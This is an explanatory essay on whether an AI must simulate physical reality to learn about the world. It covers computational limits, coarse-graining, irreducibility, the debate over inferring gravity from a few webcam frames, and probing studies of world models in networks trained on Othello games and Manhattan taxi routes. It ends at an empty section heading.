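# Must an AI system simulate reality to learn what it needs to know about the world?

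## What simulating reality would mean, and why people disagree about it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that does science or acts in the world needs a way to predict what will happen. One way is simulation, which means computing step by step how a system changes from stated rules and a starting state. Weather services simulate the atmosphere every day, and engineers simulate bridges before building them. A much stronger claim in debates about advanced AI is that a machine could understand the world, or overtake human science, only by simulating physical reality itself.

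Sceptics use the claim that AI must simulate reality to argue that such a machine is impossible. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Kaj Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), argues that exact simulation grows exponentially in complexity while errors accumulate in any simplified model, and that this sets a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Optimists accept the same premise but think the simulation is feasible. Isaac King, whose reader comment prompted Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, holds that the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple deterministic rules. On this view, developers could simulate the world and train a neural network (a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs fit its examples) on the results, so experiments would matter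 far less.

Other people expect an AI to learn most of what it needs from text and sensors, and to simulate only some things. Sotala leans this way. He argues that no intelligence can rely on calculating every possibility, and that both people and machines have to learn the world's regularities.

### Three meanings of "simulate"

A total simulation, which nobody has built, would track every physical detail of the world or of a large part of it. An ordinary scientific simulation covers a single system at a level of detail its builder chooses. For example, a structural engineer's simulation of a bridge includes beams, joints and loads, but not atoms. A world model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what happens next or what an action would cause. It may be coarse and incomplete, and a trained system forms it from data, without a programmer writing the rules. A learned simulator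 is a neural network that a developer trains, on recorded or simulated data, specifically to predict a system's next state, and then runs in place of hand-written rules.

People get by with very incomplete world models. Sotala, drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's research into expertise, describes how a firefighter decides what to do. At a typical garage fire, the firefighter simulates nothing, because the situation is familiar and the usual response comes to mind with it. In an awkward rescue, the firefighter runs a short mental simulation, imagining a harness attached to the trapped person at different points and considering whether it would put a dangerous force on the body. The firefighter already knows from experience which few things to include in the simulation.

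The sceptical argument shifts between two of these meanings. An AI probably cannot act well without a world model, meaning something that predicts consequences, and it certainly cannot run a total simulation, for arithmetical reasons given below. The argument works only if a useful world model must be nearly as detailed as a total simulation, and the firefighter is already a counterexample. Optimists have a similar difficulty. The simulations that need little computing power today do so because their builders left out nearly everything, and the builders had to learn from the real thing what they could safely leave out.

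### Laws and particular facts

An AI with a complete and correct set of physical laws would still lack most of what people mean by knowledge of the world. The law of gravitation determines how a planet moves, given its position and velocity, but not how many planets the sun has. Particular facts like these make up the starting state of any prediction, and no law supplies them. They include where things are, what a company charges, which side of the road people drive on and what a customer intends to do tomorrow. The customer's intention is a physical state of a brain, so the laws apply to it too, but it is still part of the starting state, and somebody has to measure the brain or ask the customer. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, makes the same point about a hypothetical war, in which no AI could deduce troop positions and morale from first principles.

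An AI can get its laws and its facts from four places.

| Source | What it supplies | What it costs, and where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Laws that other people worked out, facts that they recorded, accounts of what people want | Very cheap to copy; holds only what somebody noticed and wrote down, mistakes included |
| Sensor recordings | Particular facts in more detail than any writer would bother with, and the regularities among them | Instruments and storage; covers only what happened in front of the sensor |
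| Experiments | The results of actions chosen to separate rival explanations | Materials, labour, sometimes danger; the process under study sets the pace |
| Simulation | The consequences of rules and starting states that somebody already has, repeatable and safe | Computing power; every error in the rules carries over, and no new particular facts come in |

Text and recordings are usually passive data, meaning that the learner did not choose what to observe, and this matters more than how much data there is. Suppose a learner has a year of readings from a house with a perfect thermostat. The heater runs hard on cold days and little on mild ones, and the room stays at 20°C. Either the heater exactly cancels the cold, or neither the heater nor the weather affects the room's temperature. Both explanations fit every reading, and both would still fit after ten more years. Researchers call this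 a problem of identifiability, because even with unlimited thought, the learner could not tell from the available data which explanation is true. An experiment, which is an action taken on the real world to see its result, would settle the question. Switching the heater off in January would show within an hour whether it affects the room.

The example is idealized. Real thermostats lag, heaters break down, and someone has usually written about what heaters do. A learner with varied passive data can therefore often avoid the mistake, though this depends on the case.

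Learning from text raises a further question about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, which people get partly through their senses. The characteristic failure of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, in which a system performs worse in the real world than in the simulator where it trained. An AI system can still learn a great deal from a simulator, because people who know a system's rules have seldom worked out everything that follows from them.

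### The price of tracking every molecule

A 250 ml glass of water illustrates how much data a total simulation would need. The water weighs about 250 grams, and 18 grams of water contain about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, so the glass holds roughly $8 \times 10^{24}$. A simulation that treats each molecule as a point would record three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. At 8 bytes per number, that is 48 bytes per molecule and about $4 \times 10^{26}$ bytes for the glass.

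Humanity stores an estimated small fraction of that. The market-research firm IDC expected the world to store 8.9 zettabytes by 2024, according to StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020); a zettabyte is $10^{21}$ bytes. Figures for 2025 from China's internet regulator, reported in 张 (2026), *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB*, allow a rough check on that forecast. China stored 2.53 zettabytes and produced about 27% of the world's new data. If other countries store as much relative to what they produce, the world holds a little over 9 zettabytes. One snapshot of the glass would then need about 45,000 times as much storage as everything humanity has saved.

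Some figures for the world's data are much larger. TechTarget's *Is your data infrastructure ready for the zettabyte era?* cites an IDC figure of 181 zettabytes for 2025. Such totals measure the data people and machines create in a year, most of which soon disappears. RCPmag's *IDC* (2021) reports that IDC put the data created in 2020 at 64 zettabytes and the world's entire storage capacity at 6.7. The glass would require about 2,000 times as much data as even the 181-zettabyte figure.

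To predict anything from a snapshot, a computer must move it forward in time. Simulations of liquid water usually advance by about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds) per step, because molecules jostle that fast. Simulating the glass for one second therefore takes around $10^{15}$ steps and $8 \times 10^{39}$ updates of single molecules, each of which requires many elementary operations.

All this treats molecules like billiard balls. An exact quantum description is far larger. A general quantum state of several particles needs a separate number for every combination of their individual states, so the count doubles with each two-state particle added. Three hundred such particles need $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $10^{90}$. A quantum computer could avoid listing these numbers because its parts would represent the parts of the water, but it would need about as many parts as the water has.

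The figure $10^{90}$ turns up again at the largest possible scale. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, asked how much computing all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the big bang. He started from a theorem of quantum mechanics by which a system's energy $E$ limits it to $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations a second, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. The energy of all the matter within the horizon follows from its density $\rho$ and the age of the universe $t$. Multiplying the permitted rate by the age gives

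$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx 10^{120},$$

with $c$ the speed of light. A similar argument from entropy limits the memory to about $10^{90}$ bits, or $10^{120}$ if gravity can store information too, which Lloyd offers provisionally because no complete quantum theory of gravity exists. For comparison, he put the work of every computer humans had built up to about 2001 at no more than some $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations, and he erred on the high side. The single second of the glass would take hundreds of millions of times more. Computers have multiplied since then, but a millionfold increase would still leave a gap of several hundred.

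Lloyd points out that his numbers are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe directly. This rules out a total simulation by any machine inside the world. Registering $10^{90}$ bits takes every degree of freedom of every particle (every independent way in which it can differ), and a computer inside the universe has only some of the particles. Compression doesn't solve this, because a memory of $N$ bits has only $2^N$ possible states. If the world has $2^M$ possible states and $M$ is larger than $N$, some different worlds must share a record. The machine would also have to track its own memory, which changes with every entry. These limits don't prevent a computer from tracking a small region exactly, provided it has more capacity than the region and some way to read the region's starting state.

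### Coarse-graining

Hardly anybody wants to know where the molecules are. Coarse-graining means replacing many small details by a few quantities that suffice for the prediction wanted, and its savings are enormous. Fill the same glass with water at 80°C, in a room at 20°C, and ask when it will be fit to drink. To a good approximation the gap between the water and the room shrinks by the same fraction in every equal interval:

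$$T(t) = T_{\text{room}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{room}})\,e^{-kt}$$

Suppose a thermometer shows 65°C after ten minutes. The gap between the water and the room has shrunk by a quarter, from 60 degrees to 45. At the same rate, it will be about 34 degrees after twenty minutes and 25 after thirty, which puts the water near 45°C. This prediction used three numbers, or 24 bytes, whereas the molecular record took $4 \times 10^{26}$ bytes.

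The rate $k$ depends on the shape of the glass and the draught in the room. In this example, it was worked out from thermometer readings. A physicist could instead estimate it from a finer simulation of heat flow. Somebody with neither a thermometer nor a glass would have to do so, and simulation is worth the computation in cases like that.

Coarse-graining works only for some questions. The cooling formula cannot predict which molecule will evaporate next. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions but the pressure hardly changes from one minute to the next. In other systems, such as weather, small differences grow instead of averaging out, until they affect the quantities people care about.

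### When no shortcut exists

The cooling formula is a shortcut, since it gives the temperature after an hour without working through the minutes before. The best argument that simulation is sometimes unavoidable is that many processes have no such shortcut. The only effective way to find their outcome is to trace each step, a property that Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, named computational irreducibility. In *A New Kind of Science*, he contrasts it with the orbit of an idealised planet, where a formula gives the position at any date directly.

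His favourite example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule turns into a new row, again and again. In the simplest kind a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Under rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is white turns black if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the outcome is reversed. From a single black cell the first rows are:

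```
step 0    . . . . # . . . .
step 1    . . . # # # . . .
step 2    . . # # . . # . .
step 3    . # # . # # # # .
step 4    # # . . # . . . #
```

The column under the starting cell reads black, black, white, black, black, and continues with no visible order. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that it does not settle into a repeating cycle in the first billion steps, and that black and white appear almost equally often. Finding the colour at step $n$ by running the rule takes on the order of $n^2$ cell updates. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether any method can find it with effort that grows more slowly than $n$. So in 2019 the absence of a real shortcut was still a conjecture, even for his own showpiece. As a caution, he notes that until the 1990s people assumed nobody could compute a distant digit of pi without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995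 Simon Plouffe found a way, though it saved less work than one might hope.

Wolfram's general argument rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly every process that is not obviously simple performs computation of the same sophistication. He concludes that no predictor can systematically outrun such a process. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he applies this to machine learning. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's history to predict the bottom half of each pattern from the top half. The network got the simple stretches right, but in the complicated stretches it was often only roughly right, with errors in the details. Longer training helped only a little. This result is what one would expect from irreducibility, though one small network tested on one automaton cannot establish a limit for all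 AI.

An AI that needed the exact outcome of such a process in advance would have to run the steps, however clever it was. Nobody has shown how many of the processes that matter are like this. Wolfram writes in the online edition of his book, Wolfram Science, that he "strongly" suspects it of most behaviour that looks complex, but this is well short of a proof. He also grants that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, aspects that a short computation can predict, and that science mostly studies these. A simple example in Rule 30 is that any cell outside the spreading triangle is white.

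Useful approximate prediction is therefore a separate question, which the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using Wolfram's own 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single summary value, and looked for a new rule that would correctly update the summaries. A new rule is correct if running the original rule and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule.

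Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, shows how this can work. Its cells can be grouped in threes, with a block counted as black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then obey rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. One step of rule 128 covers three steps of rule 146. A run of black blocks loses one block at each end per step, so a run of length $L$ has length $L - 2t$ after $t$ steps of rule 128, and this formula gives the result without simulation. It leaves out all detail narrower than a block, so anyone who needs the fine pattern still has to run rule 146.

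Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including rule 30, and could not tell whether the obstacle was fundamental or just a lack of computing power. Some of the successes are also limited. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they knew had been proved irreducible, and the simple rule they found for it records only that a certain pattern of five cells never forms again after the start. Nobody has proved rule 146 irreducible. Still, the work shows that a system can be irreducible in its details yet predictable at the scale a person cares about. People have to find out case by case whether a given protein or economy has a coarse description that answers their question.

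Irreducibility also limits human scientists as much as machines, so by itself it gives no reason to think that an AI could not surpass them. Sotala replies to Lawrence that a limit on prediction does not mean that humans are close to it. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. They did this by weighing evidence, without simulating the physical world.

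Irreducibility doesn't support the hope of skipping experiments either. If a process has no shortcut, a simulation must go through the same steps as the real process, which does so without any computation and from the correct starting state. Simulating is worthwhile when the computer runs faster than the process, or when the process is dangerous or has not happened yet. Observing the glass of water is quicker than simulating it molecule by molecule.

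## Three frames of a falling apple: how much can be inferred from little data

An AI that starts without the laws of physics has to infer them from observations before it can simulate anything, and people disagree widely about how many observations that would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a much-quoted claim in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame of a falling apple. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, explains falling by the curvature of space and time, whereas Newton's older theory explains it by a force between masses.

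### The story

In the story, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Over about a month and a half they spell out 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. The people in this world are much cleverer than real ones and have years to think. Their two leading theories are that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton theories. The third grid shows how motions speed up and slow down, and people make major revisions to the laws they had inferred. The fourth adds little, and the later ones look as expected.

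The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its builders. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. The story can't be evidence for this, since Yudkowsky decided what the grids would reveal. Some details also fit a more modest view of how much can be inferred from little data. After millennia the humans still don't fully know the aliens' physics, and before they build anything they get onto the aliens' internet and read physics papers reporting the aliens' experiments.

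The claim about the apple can be read weakly, to mean that the AI would only have general relativity on its list of possibilities, or strongly, to mean that it would rate the theory as likely. Yudkowsky's wording favours the weak reading, because he adds that general relativity is "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics. Much of the later argument has been about the strong reading.

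### The ideal reasoner behind the claim

Yudkowsky measures efficiency against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the basic question as how likely a universal computer is to print a given string when it runs a randomly chosen program. If coin flips write the program, a particular program of $L$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$, so shorter programs start with more weight. The reasoner then compares what each program predicted with what happened. For two theories $A$ and $B$, with program lengths $L_A$ and $L_B$, and data $D$:

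$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = 2^{\,L_B-L_A}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory. Before any data, the odds against it are $2^{100}$ to 1, or about $10^{30}$ to 1. For the two theories to become equally probable, the frames would have to be about $10^{30}$ times more probable under general relativity than under Newton's theory.

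A hundred bits of data could raise the odds of Einstein's theory over Newton's by a factor of 2^100, if each were twice as probable under Einstein's. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits, so there are plenty of bits. But nearly all of them depend on the apple's colour, the lighting and sensor noise, and are equally probable under both theories of gravity. Yudkowsky agrees, writing that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

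On the weak reading, Yudkowsky is right, but almost trivially so. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) connects Solomonoff's method with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and with Occam's razor, the preference for simple ones. A reasoner that follows Epicurus's advice has general relativity on its list before it sees the first frame. Yudkowsky presumably meant something in between, that the frames would move the theory onto a shortlist. Whether they would depends on how many shorter programs also produce those frames.

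*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves a theorem that supports him, about predictors that average over many hypotheses. A predictor's surprise, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Over any sequence, the averaging predictor's total surprise exceeds that of any hypothesis in its pool by at most a fixed amount, which is $L$ bits for a hypothesis with a starting weight of $2^{-L}$. If a program of 5,000 bits predicted everything the webcam would ever show, the ideal reasoner's total surprise would never exceed 5,000 bits, far less than one frame contains.

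However, a program that prints frames needs the starting state as well as the laws, and describing the apple, the light and the camera probably takes far more bits than the equations do. The theorem also covers only prediction. A reasoner can predict every frame perfectly and still not know which of several theories is true, if they all imply the same frames.

Nobody could run the full recipe. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a simple program can generate a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the predictor predicts, so the predictor never learns the sequence. No computable method can therefore learn every computable pattern, and a real machine can only approximate the ideal.

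The length of a theory also depends on the programming language. Any universal language can simulate any other with a fixed number of extra bits, which becomes negligible per bit of data over a long enough sequence. For one particular sequence, though, Sterkenburg notes that switching languages can change the ratio of the assigned probabilities to "literally anything". A language with curved geometry built in might make general relativity the shorter theory. Three frames are a short sequence, so which theory they favor would depend heavily on the choice of language, which the data don't settle.

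### titotal's reply, frame by frame

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues against the strong reading. He grants that the early frames would reveal a lot. The first frame rules out an enormous range of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, the patterns near its centre have moved more than those near its edge, and some have vanished on one side while new ones have appeared on the other, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that motion need not be steady.

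Three frames give exactly one measurement of acceleration. If the apple's heights are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ at equal intervals $\Delta t$, then

$$a = \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

Any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so it takes at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. The measured acceleration is also in pixels per frame squared, because the file doesn't include the apple's size or the camera's frame rate.

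Further frames would confirm that the acceleration is constant, but after that they would add little. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could show that the first 2,000 had not. He compares this to using a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which produces a huge file containing almost no information.

Constant acceleration fits many theories. The camera might be aboard a spaceship under steady thrust, the ground might attract things through some unseen property like electric charge, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. To someone who has never heard of planets, Newton's theory might well seem less plausible than these. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel, with no visible pull towards each other. To explain this, a Newtonian has to postulate something off-screen about $10^{25}$ times as massive as an apple, with its centre millions of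 times farther away than anything in view.

The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam. titotal's arithmetic has slips here. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart,

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times 0.1\times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{N}$$

Dividing by 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of about $2.7\times10^{-11}$ m/s², ten times the value he prints. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, not the tenth of a nanometre he gives. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not five days. His conclusion still holds after these corrections. If one pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is about seven billion times the attraction between the apples.

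Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s with dedicated apparatus. He hung a rod level from a thin wire, with a small ball at each end, so that the Earth's downward pull did not turn it but even a weak sideways pull could. He placed balls of about 160 kg near the small ones, each pulling 1,600 times as hard as an apple would at the same distance. An enclosure kept out draughts, and he could move the heavy balls to the other side and watch the rod swing the other way. titotal argues that such an arrangement does not come about by accident in front of a webcam.

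Einstein's theory is even harder to tell from Newton's. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections are of the order of $GM/Rc^2$, or seven parts in ten billion, where $M$ and $R$ are the Earth's mass and radius. In three frames at 30 per second, an apple falls about two centimetres from rest, so the correction to its fall is much smaller than an atom. The classic evidence came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained (titotal gives 38), where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The other famous test, the bending of starlight near the sun by 1.75 arcseconds, required photographs during an eclipse.

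titotal also plays a trick on his readers. He shows an apple and some grass, invites them to look for general relativity in the pictures, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The code that drew them contains neither theory of gravity. Any AI that deduced general relativity from those two images would have deduced something false about the world that produced them.

### Real balls, filmed from a bridge

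De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) tried a version of the experiment with many more frames in *Discovery of Physics from Data*. They used films of balls that fell about 35 metres from a bridge in Vancouver, recorded on a hand-held tablet at 15 frames a second, or roughly 40 frames per fall. They gave their algorithm a list of possible terms, built from a ball's height and velocity, and it searched for a short equation for the ball's acceleration.

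When the algorithm handled each ball separately, most of its equations made acceleration depend on height, which has almost no effect at this scale. Two equations included no air resistance. The results improved once the researchers required all the balls to share the same terms, which left only a constant and a velocity term. But the fitted constant for the baseball was 8.51 m/s² on one drop and 7.56 on the next, when gravity's true value is about 9.8. The baseball's velocity term also had the wrong sign, as if the air were pushing the ball down.

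The experiment used an old regression method on shaky video, so it doesn't show the limit of what a superintelligence could infer. The researchers had to tell the method that the equation was about acceleration and that different balls obey a similar law. *Visual Physics* (2019), which tries to find laws directly from video, likewise assumes a single known object and frames in the right order. *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) later fitted data from the same bridge drops better than three textbook models did, but a closer fit to a ball's path doesn't explain why the ball falls.

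### What the defenders answer

Defenders of Yudkowsky's broader point reply that no real system will be limited to three frames. A webcam at 30 frames a second records 2.6 million a day, and an AI with internet access would have centuries of other people's measurements. titotal agrees that a real system would be far less constrained. But the gain comes from the variety of the data. Another million frames of apples would do little to help an AI choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, but one table of Mercury's positions, measured with good telescopes over many decades, would help a great deal.

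They also argue that humans extract little of what their data contain, which is Yudkowsky's point too. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat human performance as the upper limit. An AI might notice something in old records that generations of scientists had missed. It might also take the spaceship theory seriously. Einstein built general relativity partly on the idea that nobody in a small closed cabin can tell thrust from gravity. This supports the weak reading more than the strong one, since even a clever idea about gravity needs evidence.

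*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, separates two limits that people in this debate often confuse. One is the "maximum inference" that a body of data permits. If someone has three siblings, and says only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. The other limit is computation, since an answer can follow from the data and still take too long to find. The essay's example is finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, where there are too many routes to check them all. Mathematicians have nevertheless found the exact shortest route for some maps with thousands of cities by ruling out most routes without trying them, so a clever method can sometimes make such a problem solvable.

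The essay concludes that a superintelligence with no prior knowledge is impossible, because intelligence consists largely of stored abstractions that a system has to build step by step. It doesn't measure how many steps gravity would take, and only calls it reasonable to assume the number is large. Its argument about computation is therefore much less secure than the one about siblings. The argument does show that the original picture is odd, since it includes an AI that is brilliant at physics but has never learned anything.

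### Theories that predict the same frames

The sibling example is a small case of non-identifiability, and the apple is a larger one. If theories $A$ and $B$ give the frames the same probability, the last factor in the formula for the odds is 1, and the frames leave the odds unchanged. A preference for short programs still favours one theory, but it would favour the same one without the frames. As with the thermostat, only a different kind of observation can distinguish between the theories.

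| Rival to Newton's theory | An observation that could separate them |
|---|---|
| The camera is on a spaceship under steady thrust | Plumb lines in distant places: on Earth they point in different directions |
| Only the ground attracts things | Cavendish's balance, where one ball attracts another |
| General relativity | Mercury's orbit, or starlight passing close to the sun |
| An animator wrote a rule for falling | Possibly none, if the AI can only watch the animation |

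Some of these theories make very slightly different predictions even for the apple. Under Newton's law, the pull grows by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall, because the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre. Under an inverse-cube law, it would be nearly five. A perfect camera in a vacuum could detect the difference, but both laws predict the same pixels for a webcam.

An AI can't identify the real world by simulating candidates that all produce the same data. Yudkowsky describes the theoretical limit as simulating every possible universe with simple physics and looking for those in which the observed data appear. An AI that did this for the apple would find its three frames in a Newtonian universe, in an Einsteinian one, aboard a spaceship and in an animation studio. It could, however, run the same simulations forward to find where their predictions differ, and so learn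 that it should ask for a torsion balance or a telescope.

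## Othello, taxi routes and planetary orbits: small models trained on records of a known world

Nobody knows all the rules of the real world, so it is hard to check how many of them an AI has learned. Several research groups avoid this problem by using small worlds whose rules they know completely: a board game, a street map, and planets circling a sun. They train a neural network on passive records of such a world, without giving it the rules or a simulator, and then examine what it has learned.

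These networks are trained by next-token prediction, which also underlies chatbots. Each record is written as a string of symbols, or tokens, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that did come next more probable. Most of the networks are transformers, which can draw on all the earlier tokens at once.

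### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players moved, so a reader has to work out all the flips to know who holds a square halfway through.

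Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was represented by one of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

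They then examined the network's activations, the numbers that each layer of a transformer computes from its input. Each layer of this network produces 512 of them per token. A probe is a separate, small classifier trained on examples with known answers to read something off the activations. Here, the probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got as few as 1.7% wrong.

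*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. Li and colleagues had partly answered this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random internal numbers, whose activations still carry traces of the moves. That probe got about 26% of squares wrong, so it couldn't work out most of the flips on its own.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through a game and adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They repeated the change in the later layers, which would otherwise have partly undone it. They then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, which differed from those on the original. The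 predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, and that therefore could not have appeared in training, with an average of 0.06 errors per case.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probe had done so badly. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The code for a black disc therefore reverses after every turn, and no fixed weighted sum can follow that. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. The researchers could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left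 0.10 errors per case. Since a weighted sum has little capacity to work out which discs have been flipped, the linear probe's accuracy largely answers the objection about probes.

Later studies have mostly strengthened the result. A probe can get many squares right without tracking any flips, because most of the board is predictable from who moved where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They report that the models learned similar features, which could be matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

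Othello-GPT thus has a world model, at least of the current position, but it doesn't work out that position by simulation in the ordinary sense, which would mean replaying the game and flipping discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to update the board move by move through a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. It must combine information from many moves in parallel.

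### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training record gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

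All three networks seemed to have learned Manhattan's streets. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible to drive, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places not in its training data. Almost every turn was legal. A linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

Legal next steps are weaker evidence of a world model than they appear to be, so a good test has to check further ahead. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

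Their own tests use the fact that a map determines where a driver can go from each place. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same final destination. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each of its steps a probability above 1%. A true map would score 1. The random-walk network scored 0.50, the shortest-route network 0.10 and the traffic network 0.05. A second test checks whether a network detects the continuations that are possible from one place but impossible from another. The random-walk network found almost all of them, and the other two each found less than a quarter.

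The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's directions. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets between their ends. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the network's map.

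Then they added detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
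| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Shortest routes have the same defect as readings from the house with the perfect thermostat. They contain no wrong turns, so they never show what happens after one. The random-walk network had more data, and more varied data, but quantity doesn't seem to be the main explanation. The traffic network was larger than the shortest-route network and had about 14 times as much data, yet it handled detours slightly worse. The random-walk result also makes the bizarre maps less alarming than they look, since the network behind one of them navigated almost perfectly when half its turns were random.

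Othello shows a similar contrast. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the original networks, the one trained on random games did well and kept playing legally after forced detours. The other, which Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games, did badly and failed as soon as the detours began. Good players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, but there were also only about 140,000 championship games, so the amount of data could explain much of the difference.

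### Kepler without Newton

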